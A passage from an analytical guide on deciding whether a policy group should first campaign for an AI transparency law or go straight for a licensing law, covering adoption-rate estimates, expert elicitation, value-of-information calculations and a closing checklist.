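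A rate of 0.10 gives the licensing law a 33% chance of passing over four years. If support falls from 50% to 42%, these estimates imply that the chance falls only to about 30% or 31%, which corresponds to a rate of about 0.09. A 15-point drop in support lowers the rate to about 0.08. For the rate to fall to the 0.07 in the example, support would have to fall by about as much as the largest drop in those experiments and stay that low for years.

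This is a rough guide, because it compares popular policies with unpopular ones rather than following one policy as its support falls. Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded from the same data that the average citizen has little or no influence on policy, in which case a drop in survey support would matter even less. Enns shows that the data can't establish this, because rich and middle-income Americans want such similar things that nobody can tell whose wishes the government followed.

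Interest groups mattered about as much as the public did in Enns's analysis. A transparency law that led developers to drop or harden their opposition to licensing could therefore change the rate without any change in the polls.

### Asking experts

Much of this information isn't in any data set, so the group will have to ask experts. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes formal questioning of experts as one of the few ways to combine scientific knowledge when a policy can't wait for conclusive evidence. Experts can also judge whether the model has the right structure, for instance whether work on the transparency law would stop progress on licensing for a year.

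*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in statistics, and asking about quantities they might observe directly. It also found little evidence to support most choices of method. For the two laws, suitable experts would include legislative staff and former lobbyists. Few of them will have a view on an annual adoption rate, but they could more easily estimate how many of ten similar legislatures would pass a licensing law within four years.

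One established procedure is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains, each expert first studies the background and makes a private estimate with written reasons. The experts then discuss their disagreements and estimate again, but they don't have to agree or change their minds.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used this protocol with nine cybersecurity experts. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Stating their confidence is meant to stop people from giving ranges that are too narrow. A single model of ransomware attacks needed 50 such estimates from each expert, while the two-law example needs only a few.

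Suppose an expert's best guess is that 30% of legislatures would pass the licensing law within four years of a transparency law, with a plausible range of 20% to 45%. That gives a rate of 0.09, with a range from 0.06 to 0.15. If the expert is only 60% confident in the range, the group should also test rates outside it. The switching value of 0.099 is well inside the range, so this expert's answers don't settle the choice.

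The group should ask each expert about both routes. One expert might give the licensing law a 40% chance without the transparency law and 48% with it, while another says 10% and 12%. The first expert's estimates are four times the second's, but both experts think the transparency law would raise the licensing law's chances by a fifth. If the group took the first figure from one expert and the second from the other, it would mistake their difference in optimism for crowding in or out.

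Language models can supply a cheap second opinion. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses them in place of a panel of experts. It cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were biased upwards. Ten runs of the same model also don't provide ten independent opinions.

Experts' estimates go out of date. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts in three rounds in January and February 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. The experts thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years, and over the three rounds they grew more sceptical that most types of measure were feasible. Less than two years later, Congress had three serious bills to consider. None has passed, so the experts may still be right, but a group using their answers today should question experts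 again.

### What it is worth to know before choosing

Before paying for more research, the group should check whether any result would change its plan. Suppose eight years are left, and the group assigns a 30% chance to crowding in, 40% to no effect and 30% to crowding out. Starting with the transparency law then removes 5.6 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the direct route, so the group starts with the law.

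If it could learn the true rate immediately, it would change its plan only in the case of crowding out, where the direct route removes 1.0 point more. That case has a 30% chance, so the knowledge is worth 0.3 points. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this the expected value of perfect information, and explains that it is the most any research could be worth. With two years left, the same knowledge is worth only 0.06 points. If the danger is also spread evenly over those two years, the knowledge is worth nothing, because the direct route is better at all three rates.

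Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study reports whether the transparency law crowds out the licensing law, and is right 80% of the time. With eight years left, it is worth 0.16 points, about half as much as perfect information. A study that is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.02 points. A weak study seldom justifies changing the plan, so two or three cheap, weak studies may be worth much less than one good one.

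Research also takes time, so *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, on tests of toxic chemicals, considers a test's duration as well as its cost. If the group stopped campaigning while it waited, even a perfect answer would have to arrive within about eight months to be worth the wait. If it campaigned for the licensing law in the meantime, a perfect answer that took a year would still be worth about 0.26 points. The group should therefore keep campaigning for the strong law while it researches the weak one.

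Some of the best evidence may come from events that will happen anyway. *CruxBench* (2026) tests how well language models can find "cruxes", questions that will be answered early and whose answers would shift a longer-range forecast. A useful crux here might be whether a licensing bill in a similar legislature loses sponsors in the six months after a transparency law passes. Suppose the group gives this a 25% chance. If it happens, the group would raise its probability of crowding out from 30% to 60%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 20%. These figures are consistent, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. The group would switch to the direct route if the bill lost sponsors, so watching for this is worth about 0.09 points, and it takes almost no effort.

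### A checklist for repeating the exercise

1. Name the catastrophe and both measures, and estimate in points how much risk each measure removes, after allowing for weak enforcement and repeal.
2. Decide how much of the weak measure's benefit the strong one would include.
3. Write down when the danger is likely to arrive and how long each measure would take to start working. Try at least one short window and one long one.
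4. Estimate the strong measure's chance of adoption with and without the weak one, from the same people and for the same period. Date the estimates.
5. Calculate every route that is really available, including a campaign for both.
6. Find the switching value for each uncertain input, and ask whether the true value could plausibly lie on the other side.
7. If it could, work out what the answer would be worth before paying or waiting for it.
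8. Choose a route, and note which events would make you change it.
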